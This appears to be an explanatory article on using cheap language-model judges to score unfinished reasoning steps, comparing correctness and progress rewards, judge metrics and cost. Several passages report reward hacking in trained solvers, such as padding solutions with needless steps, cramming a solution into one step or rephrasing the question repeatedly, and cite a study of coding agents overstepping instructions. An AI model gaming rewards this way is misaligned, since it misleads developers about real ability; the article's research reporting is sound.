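# Using a cheaper language model to judge intermediate reasoning progress

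## How a language model judges unfinished reasoning

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that assesses text a model has written. Before such judges existed, evaluators mostly chose between expert graders, who are thorough but slow and expensive, and automatic metrics that count word overlap with a reference text. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the LLM judge as an attempt to combine an expert's attention to context with the low cost of an automatic metric.

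Most LLM judges grade finished answers, but a judge of unfinished reasoning evaluates the steps in a partial solution from another model, called the solver. A step is one unit of the solver's work, such as a line of argument or an agent's action, and everything up to a given step is the prefix. The judge may assess whether a step is correct or how much progress it makes, and a correct step may make no progress.

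A school problem is enough to show this. A rectangle has a perimeter of 30 and is twice as long as it is wide. What is its area? Suppose a solver writes:

1. Let the width be w, so the length is 2w.
2. The perimeter is 2(w + 2w), so 6w = 30.
3. 30 is an even number.
4. So w = 6.
5. The length is 12, and the area is 6 × 12 = 72.

The correct width is 5 and the correct area is 50. Steps 1 and 2 are fine. Step 3 is true but useless. Step 4 gets the division wrong, and step 5 multiplies correctly but starts from the wrong width.

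### What goes in and what comes out

Gu and colleagues write judging with a language model as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the material under assessment, C is its context (mostly the prompt), ⊕ joins the two, P is the language model and E is the evaluation. For a step judge, x is the prefix, and C holds the problem, the criteria and sometimes a reference solution, which the developer takes as correct.

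A model's judgment depends heavily on the criteria it is given. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) uses a prompt that tells a model to give the number of the first erroneous step in its own solution. A step counts as erroneous if the model cannot justify the step's claims from the problem and the earlier verified steps. In the rectangle example, step 3 meets this standard and step 4 is the first that doesn't. The prompt also tells the model that the final answer is wrong, which nobody can know about a solution still in progress.

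When a reference solution is available, the judge can check each prefix against it instead. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, break the reference into reasoning points, the intermediate results that a solver should reach, and have a judge count how many each prefix contains. If the points for the rectangle are "6w = 30", "w = 5" and "the area is 50", the count rises to one at step 2 and stays there to the end.

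Gu and colleagues sort judge outputs into scores, yes/no labels, comparisons between two candidates, and choices among several options. Step judges mostly return labels, often more than one per step. The rubric prompt in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists things a good solution does and mistakes a solution might make. For each item, the judge returns true or false and the number of the step where the item applies. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. For every action, its judge reports which subgoal the action targets, whether that subgoal is feasible, whether the action makes progress on it, and whether the action completes it.

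Someone also has to decide where one step ends and the next begins. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test set of mathematical solutions with expert labels, splits solutions at blank lines. Because some solvers used many blank lines and others hardly any, the team first had a language model re-divide the text into logically complete steps. Fu and colleagues used a simpler method for one set of mathematical problems, cutting each attempt into four equal chunks.

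### Why not just check the final answer?

When a final answer can be checked, checking it takes little compute and the result is hard to dispute. Developers use these checks to train solvers through reinforcement learning. The solver attempts a problem several times, a program gives an "outcome reward" to the attempts that end in the right answer, and training makes similar attempts more likely.

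Training is harder when right answers are rare. If a task has n parts and the solver gets through each with probability p, a whole attempt succeeds with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.9 and 50 parts, that is about one attempt in 200. Fu and colleagues prove, under similar assumptions, that the signal-to-noise ratio of a training update shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). One of their simulated tasks took more than 12 million attempts to produce a single success.

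This especially affects GRPO, a popular training method that compares attempts at the same problem with one another. If every attempt fails, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from them. With a success rate of 5% and eight attempts, that happens about two times in three. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that two small solvers failed every attempt on 42% to 46% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 79% to 83% of those in the harder DAPO-MATH. After a full pass of training, the figures were still about 40% and 78%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same pattern in training a 14-billion-parameter model to fix real software bugs, where only about 5% of attempts passed any test. The engineering work kept the training stable but did not give the model any new ability to fix bugs.

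Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that fails at the first subgoal and one that fails at the ninth both score zero. The rectangle solver also scores zero, and training then discourages steps 1 and 2 along with the bad division. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) considers two attempts that start with the same good steps, where only one ends well. The outcome reward encourages those steps in one attempt and discourages them in the other. Working out which steps were responsible for the result is called credit assignment. *InT* (2026) concentrates on failed attempts because they are plentiful on hard problems and an outcome reward discards them.

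A solution can also reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Experts checked the solutions in Zheng and colleagues' test set. Among those with correct final answers, they found a wrong step in 3.5% of solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of solutions in the hardest olympiad-level group. The solvers were open models from 2024, so the exact shares are probably different for current models. The rise with difficulty is the more useful finding, and it held for every solver in the set.

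*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) observes that in step-by-step checking, the first step a checker rejects may be where an earlier mistake becomes visible. For example, a judge could accept "w = 6", notice at step 5 that a 6 by 12 rectangle has a perimeter of 36, and blame step 5 for the earlier mistake.

Many tasks have no final answer that a program can check. In a proof, for example, the steps are the answer. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, also list creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent work. They add that a judge's scores remain proxies for what the developer wants. This is the main drawback of using a judge for any task, whether its imperfect signal replaces an exact one or is the only signal available.

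### Three meanings of "stronger judge"

A "stronger judge" can mean a larger model, a reasoning judge (one that writes a chain of thought before its verdict), or a model set to a higher reasoning effort, which on many current models controls how much they think before answering. People often change all three at once by moving from a small model that answers immediately to a flagship model on its highest setting, and then cannot tell which change helped.

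A judge is cheap if it costs much less per judgment than the strongest one available, so a small model that reasons before judging can still qualify. Decision models are at the opposite extreme from reasoning judges, because they return probabilities for fixed questions without generating any text.

Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) runs Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters as judges, each with reasoning on and off. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) makes the same comparison with a 4-billion-parameter model on JudgeBench, where the judge picks the correct one of two complete answers. The model's accuracy was 65.6% without reasoning and 84.0% with it. GPT-5.6, a frontier model, reached 84.4% without reasoning. On this test, reasoning therefore made up for a large difference in size, although the small model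 took a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop. The same trade-off may not hold for judging single steps, because JudgeBench tests only complete answers.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had models label each step of solutions to olympiad-level problems, and scored them from 0 to 100 on a measure that requires both accepting good steps and catching bad ones. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B rose from 59.7 at low reasoning effort to 70.9 at high effort, and gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 to 74.6. Extra effort raised each model's score by more than eleven points, while using the model with six times the parameters raised the low-effort score by less than two.

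A little reasoning can also make a judge less accurate, even when a lot makes it more accurate. Wang and colleagues ran three sizes of GPT-5.6 at six effort settings, starting from none. The middle-sized model's average agreement with human step labels was 77.2 out of 100 with no reasoning, 75.6 at low effort and 80.9 at the maximum. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026), which grades computer games built by coding agents, runs two of the same sizes, each at four effort levels. Separating the effect of size from that of effort requires testing each size at several effort levels, as both studies do.

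### How to score a judge

Testing a judge requires labels from people, and it isn't obvious how to label step 5 of the rectangle example, which multiplies correctly but uses a wrong width. Pandit and colleagues label strictly, counting any step built on an earlier mistake as wrong. Zheng and colleagues consider such steps debatable and record only the earliest error. Under strict labels, steps 1 to 3 are correct and steps 4 and 5 are wrong. Here is how four possible judges would do against those labels.

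| Judge's verdicts | Step accuracy | True positive rate | True negative rate | Balanced F1 | Macro-F1 | Cohen's kappa | First error named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every step | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | None (wrong) |
| Rejects only step 5 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.55 | Step 5 (wrong) |
| Rejects only step 4 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.55 | Step 4 (right) |
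| Rejects steps 3, 4 and 5 | 80% | 67% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.62 | Step 3 (wrong) |

Step accuracy is the share of steps on which the judge agrees with the label. The true positive rate is the share of correct steps that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong steps that it rejects. "Positive" means "correct" here, as in Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*. Readers used to medical tests, where a positive result is bad news, may expect the reverse. Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the two rates. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either rate is low:

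Balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

The first row of the table shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide. A judge that accepts every step has an accuracy equal to the share of steps that are correct. It scores 60% on the rectangle, and would score 95% on a solution with 19 good steps and one bad one, despite missing the only error. On balanced accuracy, such a judge scores 50% regardless of how many steps are correct, and on balanced F1 it scores zero.

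Real models come close to this. In Pandit and colleagues' data, 58% of steps are correct. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, had a balanced accuracy of 54.3% and a balanced F1 of 18.4% on these steps. Those two scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 10% of the wrong ones. Its plain step accuracy would be roughly 61%, which would make it look mediocre rather than useless.

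First-error accuracy, a stricter measure, is the share of solutions for which the judge names exactly the first wrong step, or reports no error when there is none. The table's second and third rows have identical step-level scores, but only the judge that rejects step 4 correctly names the first error. Zheng and colleagues compute this accuracy separately for flawed and flawless solutions and take the harmonic mean, which they call F1. A judge that locates the first error in 6 of 10 flawed solutions and clears 9 of 10 flawless ones gets 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.72. Pandit and colleagues use the same formula but call it balanced F1 to distinguish it from ordinary F1.

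F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one label. For the label "wrong", precision is the share of rejected steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the judge rejected. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The judge that rejects steps 3, 4 and 5 has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1 for "wrong", which gives an F1 of 0.8. For "correct", its precision is 1 and its recall is 2/3, so the F1 is again 0.8, and so is the macro-F1. Wang and colleagues use macro-F1 to compare their judges with human annotators.

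Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge and the labellers use each label. The judge that rejects only step 5 agrees with the labels on 80% of steps. It accepts 80% of steps, and 60% are labelled acceptable, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and kappa is 0.24 / 0.44, or 0.55. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa is also useful for checking the labels. Two people labelling independently for Wang and colleagues reached a kappa between 0.85 and 0.99, depending on the question.

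When errors are very rare, kappa can be near zero or negative even if the judge agrees with the correct labels on most steps. Suppose 2 steps in 100 are wrong and the judge rejects 2 others instead. The judge and the labels agree on 96% of steps, but the agreement expected by chance is slightly higher, so kappa is −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their instructions, reports this effect. Its judge Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one kind of violation and about −0.02 on another that agents rarely committed. The low figure is largely due to the rarity of the violation, so the true negative rate and the number of errors in the test set should be reported alongside kappa.

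## Choosing whether to score correctness or progress

All of these measures compare a judge's labels with a person's, so a developer first has to decide what the labels mean. The main choice is between correctness and progress. The two often agree, but they differ on steps like "30 is an even number" in the rectangle example.

A correct but useless step does little harm in a single solution, but a solver rewarded for correct steps during training may learn to write more of them. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes this happening to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. One reward scheme gave 40% of the weight to the average correctness of the steps and 60% to the judge's verdict on the whole solution. The model learned to break simple operations into needless sub-steps. Its training reward kept rising, but its test accuracy was the lowest of all the schemes compared. Another scheme divided the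 reward by the number of steps, and the model learned to put the entire solution in one step, which scored 1 out of 1. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) also reported unnecessary steps and nonsensical text from models trained on step-level rewards. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), cites other studies in which models padded their solutions without getting more answers right.

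Correctness rewards can still help. The best scheme in *ScalePRM* used step labels only where they agreed with the verdict on the whole solution. It averaged 44.0% accuracy on three benchmarks, compared with 38% for training on checked final answers. It too produced padded solutions until the team added step penalties. The effect in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) was much smaller. Adding correctness judgments to the reward raised the solver's success rate by 1.2% with one attempt per problem and lowered it by 0.5% with eight.

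### Progress as a change in the probability of success

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, define the progress of a step as the change it makes in the probability of eventually reaching a correct answer:

Progress of step h = Q(prefix up to step h) − Q(prefix up to step h − 1)

Q is the probability that a model continuing from the prefix will finish correctly. To estimate it, a developer samples several continuations and counts how many reach the right answer. If 7 out of 10 succeed from one prefix and 9 out of 10 succeed after one more step, that step's progress is about 0.2. Reinforcement learning researchers call this difference the step's advantage.

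Scoring a step by Q itself mixes the quality of the step with the quality of the position before it. Setlur and colleagues give an example with two partial solutions, where the next step lowers the probability of success by 0.05 in the more promising one and raises it by 0.20 in the other. A search that ranks by Q keeps the first solution and drops the second, even though only the second made progress.

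The result also depends on which model writes the continuations. Setlur and colleagues call this model the prover and argue that it should be different from the solver. If the solver serves as its own prover, the training update is the same as with outcome rewards alone. A very weak prover fails from almost every prefix and a very strong one succeeds from almost every prefix, so in both cases nearly every step shows zero progress. In the rectangle example, a strong prover might correct "w = 6" and still answer 50, so the bad division would not lower the estimated chance of success. When the team rewarded solvers with a strong prover's Q, the solvers learned to rephrase the question repeatedly without solving it.

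A short calculation shows why a moderate prover works best. Suppose the solver succeeds 20% of the time from one prefix and 40% from another. One way to build a stronger prover is to let the solver try K times and keep the best attempt, which succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the success rate of a single try. With K = 4, the success rates become 59% and 87%, so the gap widens from 20 points to 28. With K = 32, both exceed 99.9% and the gap nearly disappears. In the team's search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter solver, K = 4 did better than K = 2 or K = 32.

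The best prover can be weaker than the solver. Search with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma solver worked better with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with the 27-billion one. In reinforcement learning, a 2-billion prover worked best for both the 2-billion and 9-billion solvers. Training with these progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7 points over training on outcome scores alone. These results are encouraging for small models, but they don't show that a weak judge would do equally well, because a prover finishes attempts rather than reading them as a judge does.

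Sampling continuations to measure progress takes a lot of compute. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut each attempt at five places, sampled four continuations from every cut, and credited each segment with the change in success rate. After equal numbers of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter solver trained this way was 1.5 points more accurate than one trained on outcome rewards. However, the continuations took up 91% of the tokens generated. With equal token budgets, the solver trained on progress rewards got 50 updates to the other's 584 and finished 14.3 points behind. With equal training time, it finished 7.8 points behind. Sampling one continuation per cut narrowed these gaps to 6.8 and 2.2 points.

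This doesn't contradict Setlur and colleagues, who trained a separate model to predict progress so that they did not have to sample continuations throughout the solver's training. Their main result, that the solver learned six times faster, compares accuracy across training iterations, which is the kind of comparison that Singh and colleagues consider misleading. The dispute is mostly about where and when the computation for estimating progress takes place. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a substitute that takes less computation because it requires no continuations. After each step, it measures the probability the solver assigns to the known correct answer and credits the step with the increase in log-probability.

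A model trained on labels based on future success also learns a different skill from one trained on labels based on correctness. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) labelled the same 860,000 solutions in two ways, once by sampling continuations and once by having an LLM judge check each step. They trained a step-scoring model on each set of labels and a third on a smaller set of human labels.

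| Source of the step labels | Finding the first error (F1) | Picking the best of eight answers (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| LLM judge | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The three models rank in opposite orders in the two columns. The differences in the last column are small, and a majority vote among the eight answers did better than all three models, at 66.2%. The differences in error-finding are much larger. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to continuations that reach the right answer from a wrong step, or a wrong answer from a right one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the correctness of the steps already taken from their value, which concerns the eventual outcome, and says the two could be unrelated. A developer who wants to find mistakes should therefore score correctness,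 even if labels from continuations are easier to collect.

### Progress as the number of reference points reached

The second definition replaces the probability with a count. Fu and colleagues call their method progressive point matching. If a reference solution contains the reasoning points p₁, …, pₙ, where pₙ is the final answer, and s is the set of points the solver has reached so far, then

φ(s) = 1(p₁ ∈ s) + 1(p₂ ∈ s) + … + 1(pₙ ∈ s)

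Each term is 1 if the solver has reached that point and 0 otherwise. The reward for a step is the number of new points it adds:

Reward = φ(after) − φ(before)

The rewards for a whole attempt add up to (φ₁ − φ₀) + (φ₂ − φ₁) + … + (φ_T − φ_{T−1}). Every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only φ_T − φ₀ remains. The solver starts with no points, so the total is φ_T, the number of points reached by the end. Splitting the same work into more steps therefore doesn't increase the solver's total reward.

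The table shows the rectangle solution's scores for correctness and for progress under each definition, using the same three reference points as before ("6w = 30", "w = 5" and "the area is 50"). The probabilities of success are invented for illustration.

| Step | Correct? | Probability of success afterwards | Change | φ afterwards | New points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 60% | – | 0 | – |
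| 1. Width w, length 2w | Yes | 70% | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. So 6w = 30 | Yes | 90% | +20 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. 30 is an even number | Yes | 90% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. So w = 6 | No | 10% | −80 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. The area is 72 | No | 0% | −10 | 1 | 0 |

Step 3, a harmless remark, gets full marks for correctness and none for progress. The two definitions of progress differ most at step 4, where the probability of success collapses but the count of points stays at one, as it did at step 3. Under Fu and colleagues' definition, progress never falls, because a solver can always return to an intermediate result it has established. This makes the count poor at locating errors. The count is also coarse, since step 1 earns nothing even though step 2 depends on it.

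Each definition of progress requires something that judging correctness does not. Sampling continuations requires a final answer that a program can check, and counting points requires a reference solution. A developer who has neither can still ask a judge directly whether a step makes progress, as Wang and colleagues do for computer-use agents.

#### Crediting a shorter route

Simple counting would penalise a solver for using a different method. For a rectangle twice as long as it is wide, the area is the square of the perimeter divided by 18. A solver who knows this can write 900 / 18 = 50 without working out the width, and so reaches only one of the three points. A solver who finds w = 5 but gets the area wrong reaches two, and so earns a higher reward for a wrong answer.

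Fu and colleagues solve this with a graph that records which points depend on which others. A point counts as reached once the solver has reached every point that depends on it. In the rectangle example, the solver with the shortcut reaches "the area is 50", which earns it credit for "w = 5" and, in turn, for "6w = 30", so it now scores three out of three.

Under this rule, progress rewards and outcome rewards have the same optimal policies if some policy (a way of choosing steps) reaches the final answer with probability 1. An attempt scores the maximum, n, if and only if it reaches the answer, because reaching the answer earns credit for every other point and no attempt can score n without it. When such a policy exists, the highest possible average score is n, and only policies that reach the answer with probability 1 achieve it. These are also the optimal policies under outcome rewards.

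The assumption is strong. Suppose a solver can learn only two policies for the rectangle problem. The first always finds w = 5 but never gets the area, so it scores 2. The second gets the area half the time and reaches no points otherwise, so it averages 1.5. Progress rewards favour the first policy, which never succeeds, and outcome rewards favour the second. Fu and colleagues acknowledge a practical version of this problem, in which the token limit is too short for the solver to finish and the best strategy under progress rewards is to collect as many points as possible. They say their experiments on real mathematics problems fall either into this case or into one where the solver has just enough tokens to finish and learns to rush. The equivalence is therefore not guaranteed for the problems where a developer would most want partial credit.

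The software also differs from the proof. The proof requires the final answer to credit everything, but for the real mathematics problems, a Gemini model drew the graphs under instructions not to let a final answer make specific derivations obsolete. In the worked example that accompanies those instructions, the final answer credits, through a chain of rules, every earlier item except the first. A correct answer reached by an unusual route could therefore earn less than full marks.

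### Training a solver on each target

Fu and colleagues compared the rewards on GSM-Infinite, which generates arithmetic word problems requiring a chosen number of operations. For each reward, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 400 million tokens. For progress, they tried scoring each attempt as a whole and scoring its four segments separately.

| Reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
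|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Correctness | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Progress, whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Progress, by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Scoring progress by segment led to more than twice the success rate of the other rewards on the longest problems, but outcome rewards did slightly better on the shortest ones. The solver could already get some of those short problems right before training, so outcome rewards had successes to reinforce, and finer credit helped little. Correctness rewards did worse than outcome rewards at every length, even though the correctness runs also included the outcome reward.

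Progress scores were useful here, but only in a carefully tuned setup. The progress runs also included the outcome reward, and removing it cut success at 24 operations from 19.1% to 6.3%, which is below the result for outcome rewards alone. The team found that the outcome reward helped the solver learn to format its answers and finish within the token limit. GRPO normally divides each reward by the standard deviation within its group of attempts. The progress runs left out this division, and restoring it cut success to 7.1%.

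The second test used POPE-hard, a set of 382 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter solver had failed to solve in any of 16 attempts. The solver could sometimes solve them after seeing the first ten paragraphs of a solution. The team trained with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per attempt, at which the solver never succeeded, and then raised the limit to about 16,000.

| Training method | Success with one attempt | Success within eight attempts |
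|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Outcome rewards | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Correctness rewards | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| Hints from the reference solution | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Progress, only in the reference's order | 0.04% | 3.2% |
| Progress, without credit for prerequisites | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Progress, full method | 3.5% | 14.8% |

The solver learned nothing from outcome rewards, as expected when every attempt fails. The full method used progress rewards alone this time and had the best results, but it still failed on more than 96% of single attempts. Crediting prerequisites helped in these runs but not consistently. When the team trained with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the solver succeeded on 3.9% of single attempts with the crediting rule and 4.1% without it.

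The choice mattered much less on easier problems. Fu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter solver on problems from the Polaris collection, where it already succeeded on 15.6% of attempts. Single-attempt accuracy on the test problems was 45.9% with progress rewards, 45.1% with correctness rewards and 44.1% with outcome rewards. The order was reversed on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 53.5% for progress rewards, 54.2% for correctness rewards and 56.0% for outcome rewards. Progress rewards therefore look most promising for long problems that the solver almost never completes.

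#### Was it the target that made the difference?

It is tempting to read these results as showing that progress is a better target than correctness. The experiments can't establish that, because the correctness runs differed from the progress runs in three ways:

- **The prompt.** One judge checked whether the reasoning was valid, and the other looked for reference points.
- **The crediting rule.** Only the progress runs gave credit for prerequisites.
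- **The context.** The correctness judge saw each segment in isolation, while the progress judge saw the whole prefix.

The missing context could be a serious handicap. Suppose the last segment of the rectangle solution reads "So w = 6. The length is 12, and the area is 6 × 12 = 72." The multiplication is right, but a judge that isn't given the earlier equation "6w = 30" can't directly check the division and could miss that w should be 5. Fu and colleagues themselves found that showing the full prefix made segment-level progress rewards less noisy, partly because solvers define their notation early.

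The two judges also seem to differ in a fourth way, which is their access to a reference solution. The published prompt for the correctness judge contains the problem and the segment but no reference solution, while the progress judge worked from a list of points drawn from one. Both judges were the same cheap model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and other judge models gave similar progress scores, so the judge's size does not explain the advantage of the progress runs. But that advantage could come as easily from the reference or the context as from scoring progress instead of correctness. A cleaner experiment would show both judges the same prefix and reference and change only what they score.

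### Valid routes that miss the reference points

The crediting rule helps a solver who takes another route only if that solver reaches a recognised point. A solver who correctly derives that the area is the squared perimeter divided by 18, but then miscalculates 900 / 18 as 45, scores zero, while one who writes "6w = 30" and gives up scores one. Such cases could be common on problems that solvers rarely finish, and training would then push the solver towards the reference's method even when its own was sound. In the POPE-hard runs, an extremely rigid rule that rewarded points only when they came in the reference's order left the solver with a lower single-attempt success rate than the untrained model.

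Alternative solutions are common enough to affect scoring. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) introduces 283 graduate-level science and mathematics problems with expert-checked solutions. It reports a second, substantially different solution for 72 of the problems and a third for 14. It compares each attempt with every available reference solution and keeps the highest score. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) instead has a model group the reference solutions by approach, find the group closest to the attempt, and build the marking scheme from that group.

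With only one reference, the judge has to be more flexible. The instructions in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describe the reference as "not necessarily the only valid solution". *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small model to write proofs, instructs its grader to match the steps of an alternative method to checkpoints with the same logical role. Fu and colleagues are stricter and tell their judge to credit a point only if some part of the attempt "exactly satisfies" it. A strict rule is easier for a cheap judge to apply, because recognising that two different lemmas serve the same purpose requires understanding both arguments.

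Even an expensive judge has trouble giving fair partial credit. Mahdavi and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its maximum thinking budget and no reference solution, to grade olympiad proofs from 0 to 7. The model was good at separating nearly correct proofs from the rest, but it gave too many points to weak and incomplete ones. On one set of proofs its average error was 2.3 points, while giving every proof the average human grade would have produced an average error of only 1.9. They suggest that a model struggles to judge progress on an approach it could not complete itself, even if it can solve the problem another way.

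A developer also has to decide whether to reward a correct result that rests on bad reasoning. Fu and colleagues tell their judge to ignore whether the reasoning behind a point was sound, so a solver who guesses "w = 5" earns the same credit as one who derives it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) is stricter, giving partial credit for finding any of five valid components of the known solution, but it tests this on only one problem. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes how to train a model for olympiad mathematics, combines progress with correctness by scoring a proof from 0 to 7 according to what it has established. If a central claim is false or unjustified, the steps that depend on it earn nothing, but independent valid milestones keep their points. A proof with only routine milestones can earn at most 2.

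When a problem has a numerical answer, the judge can ignore soundness at tolerable risk, because a final check will catch most bad guesses. A proof has no such check, so a judge that rewards unsupported claims would train the solver to make them. The combined scale is safer for proofs, but it requires the judge to verify the argument as well as find the milestones in it.

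## Judging steps against a reference solution

With a reference solution, a judge can do much of its work by matching instead of solving. Without one, the judge has to divide 30 by 6 to reject "w = 6" in the rectangle example, and the equivalent check on an olympiad problem can be as hard as solving the problem. If the developer supplies a solution that contains "w = 5", the judge only has to find the solver's value for w and see that it differs.

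To match a step to the reference, the judge has to recognise "the shorter side is 5" as the same result as "w = 5", but give no credit for "suppose w were 5", which only assumes it. When the solver does something the reference doesn't cover, the judge has to work out the mathematics itself. But most of the work is closer to careful reading than to mathematics, so a small model has a better chance of doing it well.

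Judging against a reference shifts the hard part to writing the reference, which only has to be done once per problem. Fu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write the reasoning points and their dependency graph, and had the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite do all the judging. On POPE-hard, each update used 16 problems with 16 attempts each, and each attempt had four segments to judge. Over 150 updates, that comes to as many as 153,600 judgments, so the price of a single judgment matters far more than the price of a reference.

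### Changing the judge and changing the prompt

Fu and colleagues also checked whether other judges would give different scores. They took eight POPE-hard problems and showed a 1.7-billion-parameter solver the first 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the reference solution. The solver then continued eight times from each starting point, for 320 attempts in total. Its attempts should contain more reference points when it has seen more of the reference. The judges' counts rose roughly in line with the amount shown and were consistent across judge models.

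The rising trend matters because the judges could have agreed with one another by all making the same mistakes. Their scores also followed a pattern that the team had set up in advance, which is some evidence that the cheap judge was adequate.

However, this is not strong evidence, because eight problems is a small sample and nobody labelled which points each attempt actually contained. The trend is also an average over many attempts, so undeserved credit and missed credit can cancel out. These errors matter more in training, because GRPO compares individual attempts at the same problem. The team did not repeat any training run with a stronger judge, so it is unknown whether one would have produced a better solver.

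The team also varied the model that writes the reasoning points, using GSM-Infinite because its problems come with a known list of points. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model recovered 99.7% of the points on problems with 8 operations and 97.1% on those with 24. Gemini 3 Flash recovered 97.7% and 96.5%. Even a small model seems able to write the points when the solution is already laid out step by step.

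The paper prints the same twelve figures for a second test, which measures how well the models reproduce the dependency graph. Two different tests would hardly ever match to four decimal places in every cell, so one set is probably a copying error, and no correction has appeared. The figures fit the test of reasoning points better, which leaves no dependable figures for the graphs. Fu and colleagues mention a single failure by the small Qwen3 model among 32 problems with 8 operations, where it left out the line defining x. One miss in 32 lists of about nine points each would give 99.7%.

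#### A better prompt for the same judge

Changing the prompt had a measurable effect. To compare prompts, the team estimated how often the solver succeeded from each starting point and checked whether the judge's average count put the starting points in the same order. They measured this with Kendall's rank correlation. Ignoring ties, it is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs that both measures put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. A standard grading prompt had a correlation of 0.768, and the team's own prompt had one of 0.856. If there were no ties, the two measures agreed on about 88% of pairs with the standard prompt and 93% with the new one.

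The standard prompt contains the problem, the criteria and the solution, and the judge answers yes or no on each criterion. With the new prompt, the judge must first copy out the passage that satisfies the criterion and explain the match in at most 15 words. It may not use the problem or the criteria as evidence. The rectangle solution has no line stating "w = 5", so a judge checking for that result would have to write "not present in rollout". This probably makes it harder for a judge to credit a result just because it read it in the criteria.

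The two prompts differ in several ways, so the improvement could come from the quotations, the explanations or the stricter rules. Writing explanations also makes the judge reason, though very briefly. And since the team chose the prompt that maximised this correlation, 0.856 may be slightly inflated. The team also suggests checking a few hand-designed attempts, where a person can see where the solver goes wrong and whether the judge's count reflects it. Either check takes little computation, and I expect most developers would gain more from it than from switching immediately to a larger judge.

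### Cheap and expensive judges on the same proofs

Human grades provide a more direct test. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) ran three cheap open-weight judges and two expensive ones on 200 attempted proofs of olympiad problems. Each judge read the problem, a reference solution and the attempt, then scored the attempt 0, 1, 6 or 7, whereas the human graders had used the full scale from 0 to 7. Grayzel counted 6 or more as a pass and measured how often each judge agreed with the human grade on whether a proof passed.

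| Judge | Reasoning setting | Pass/fail agreement | Cohen's kappa | Rank correlation | Cost for 200 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Extra high | 87.5% | 0.716 | 0.623 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Default | 86.0% | 0.664 | 0.660 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Adaptive | 85.5% | 0.680 | 0.715 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 84.0% | 0.645 | 0.704 | $28.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Default | 84.0% | 0.655 | 0.714 | $7.07 |
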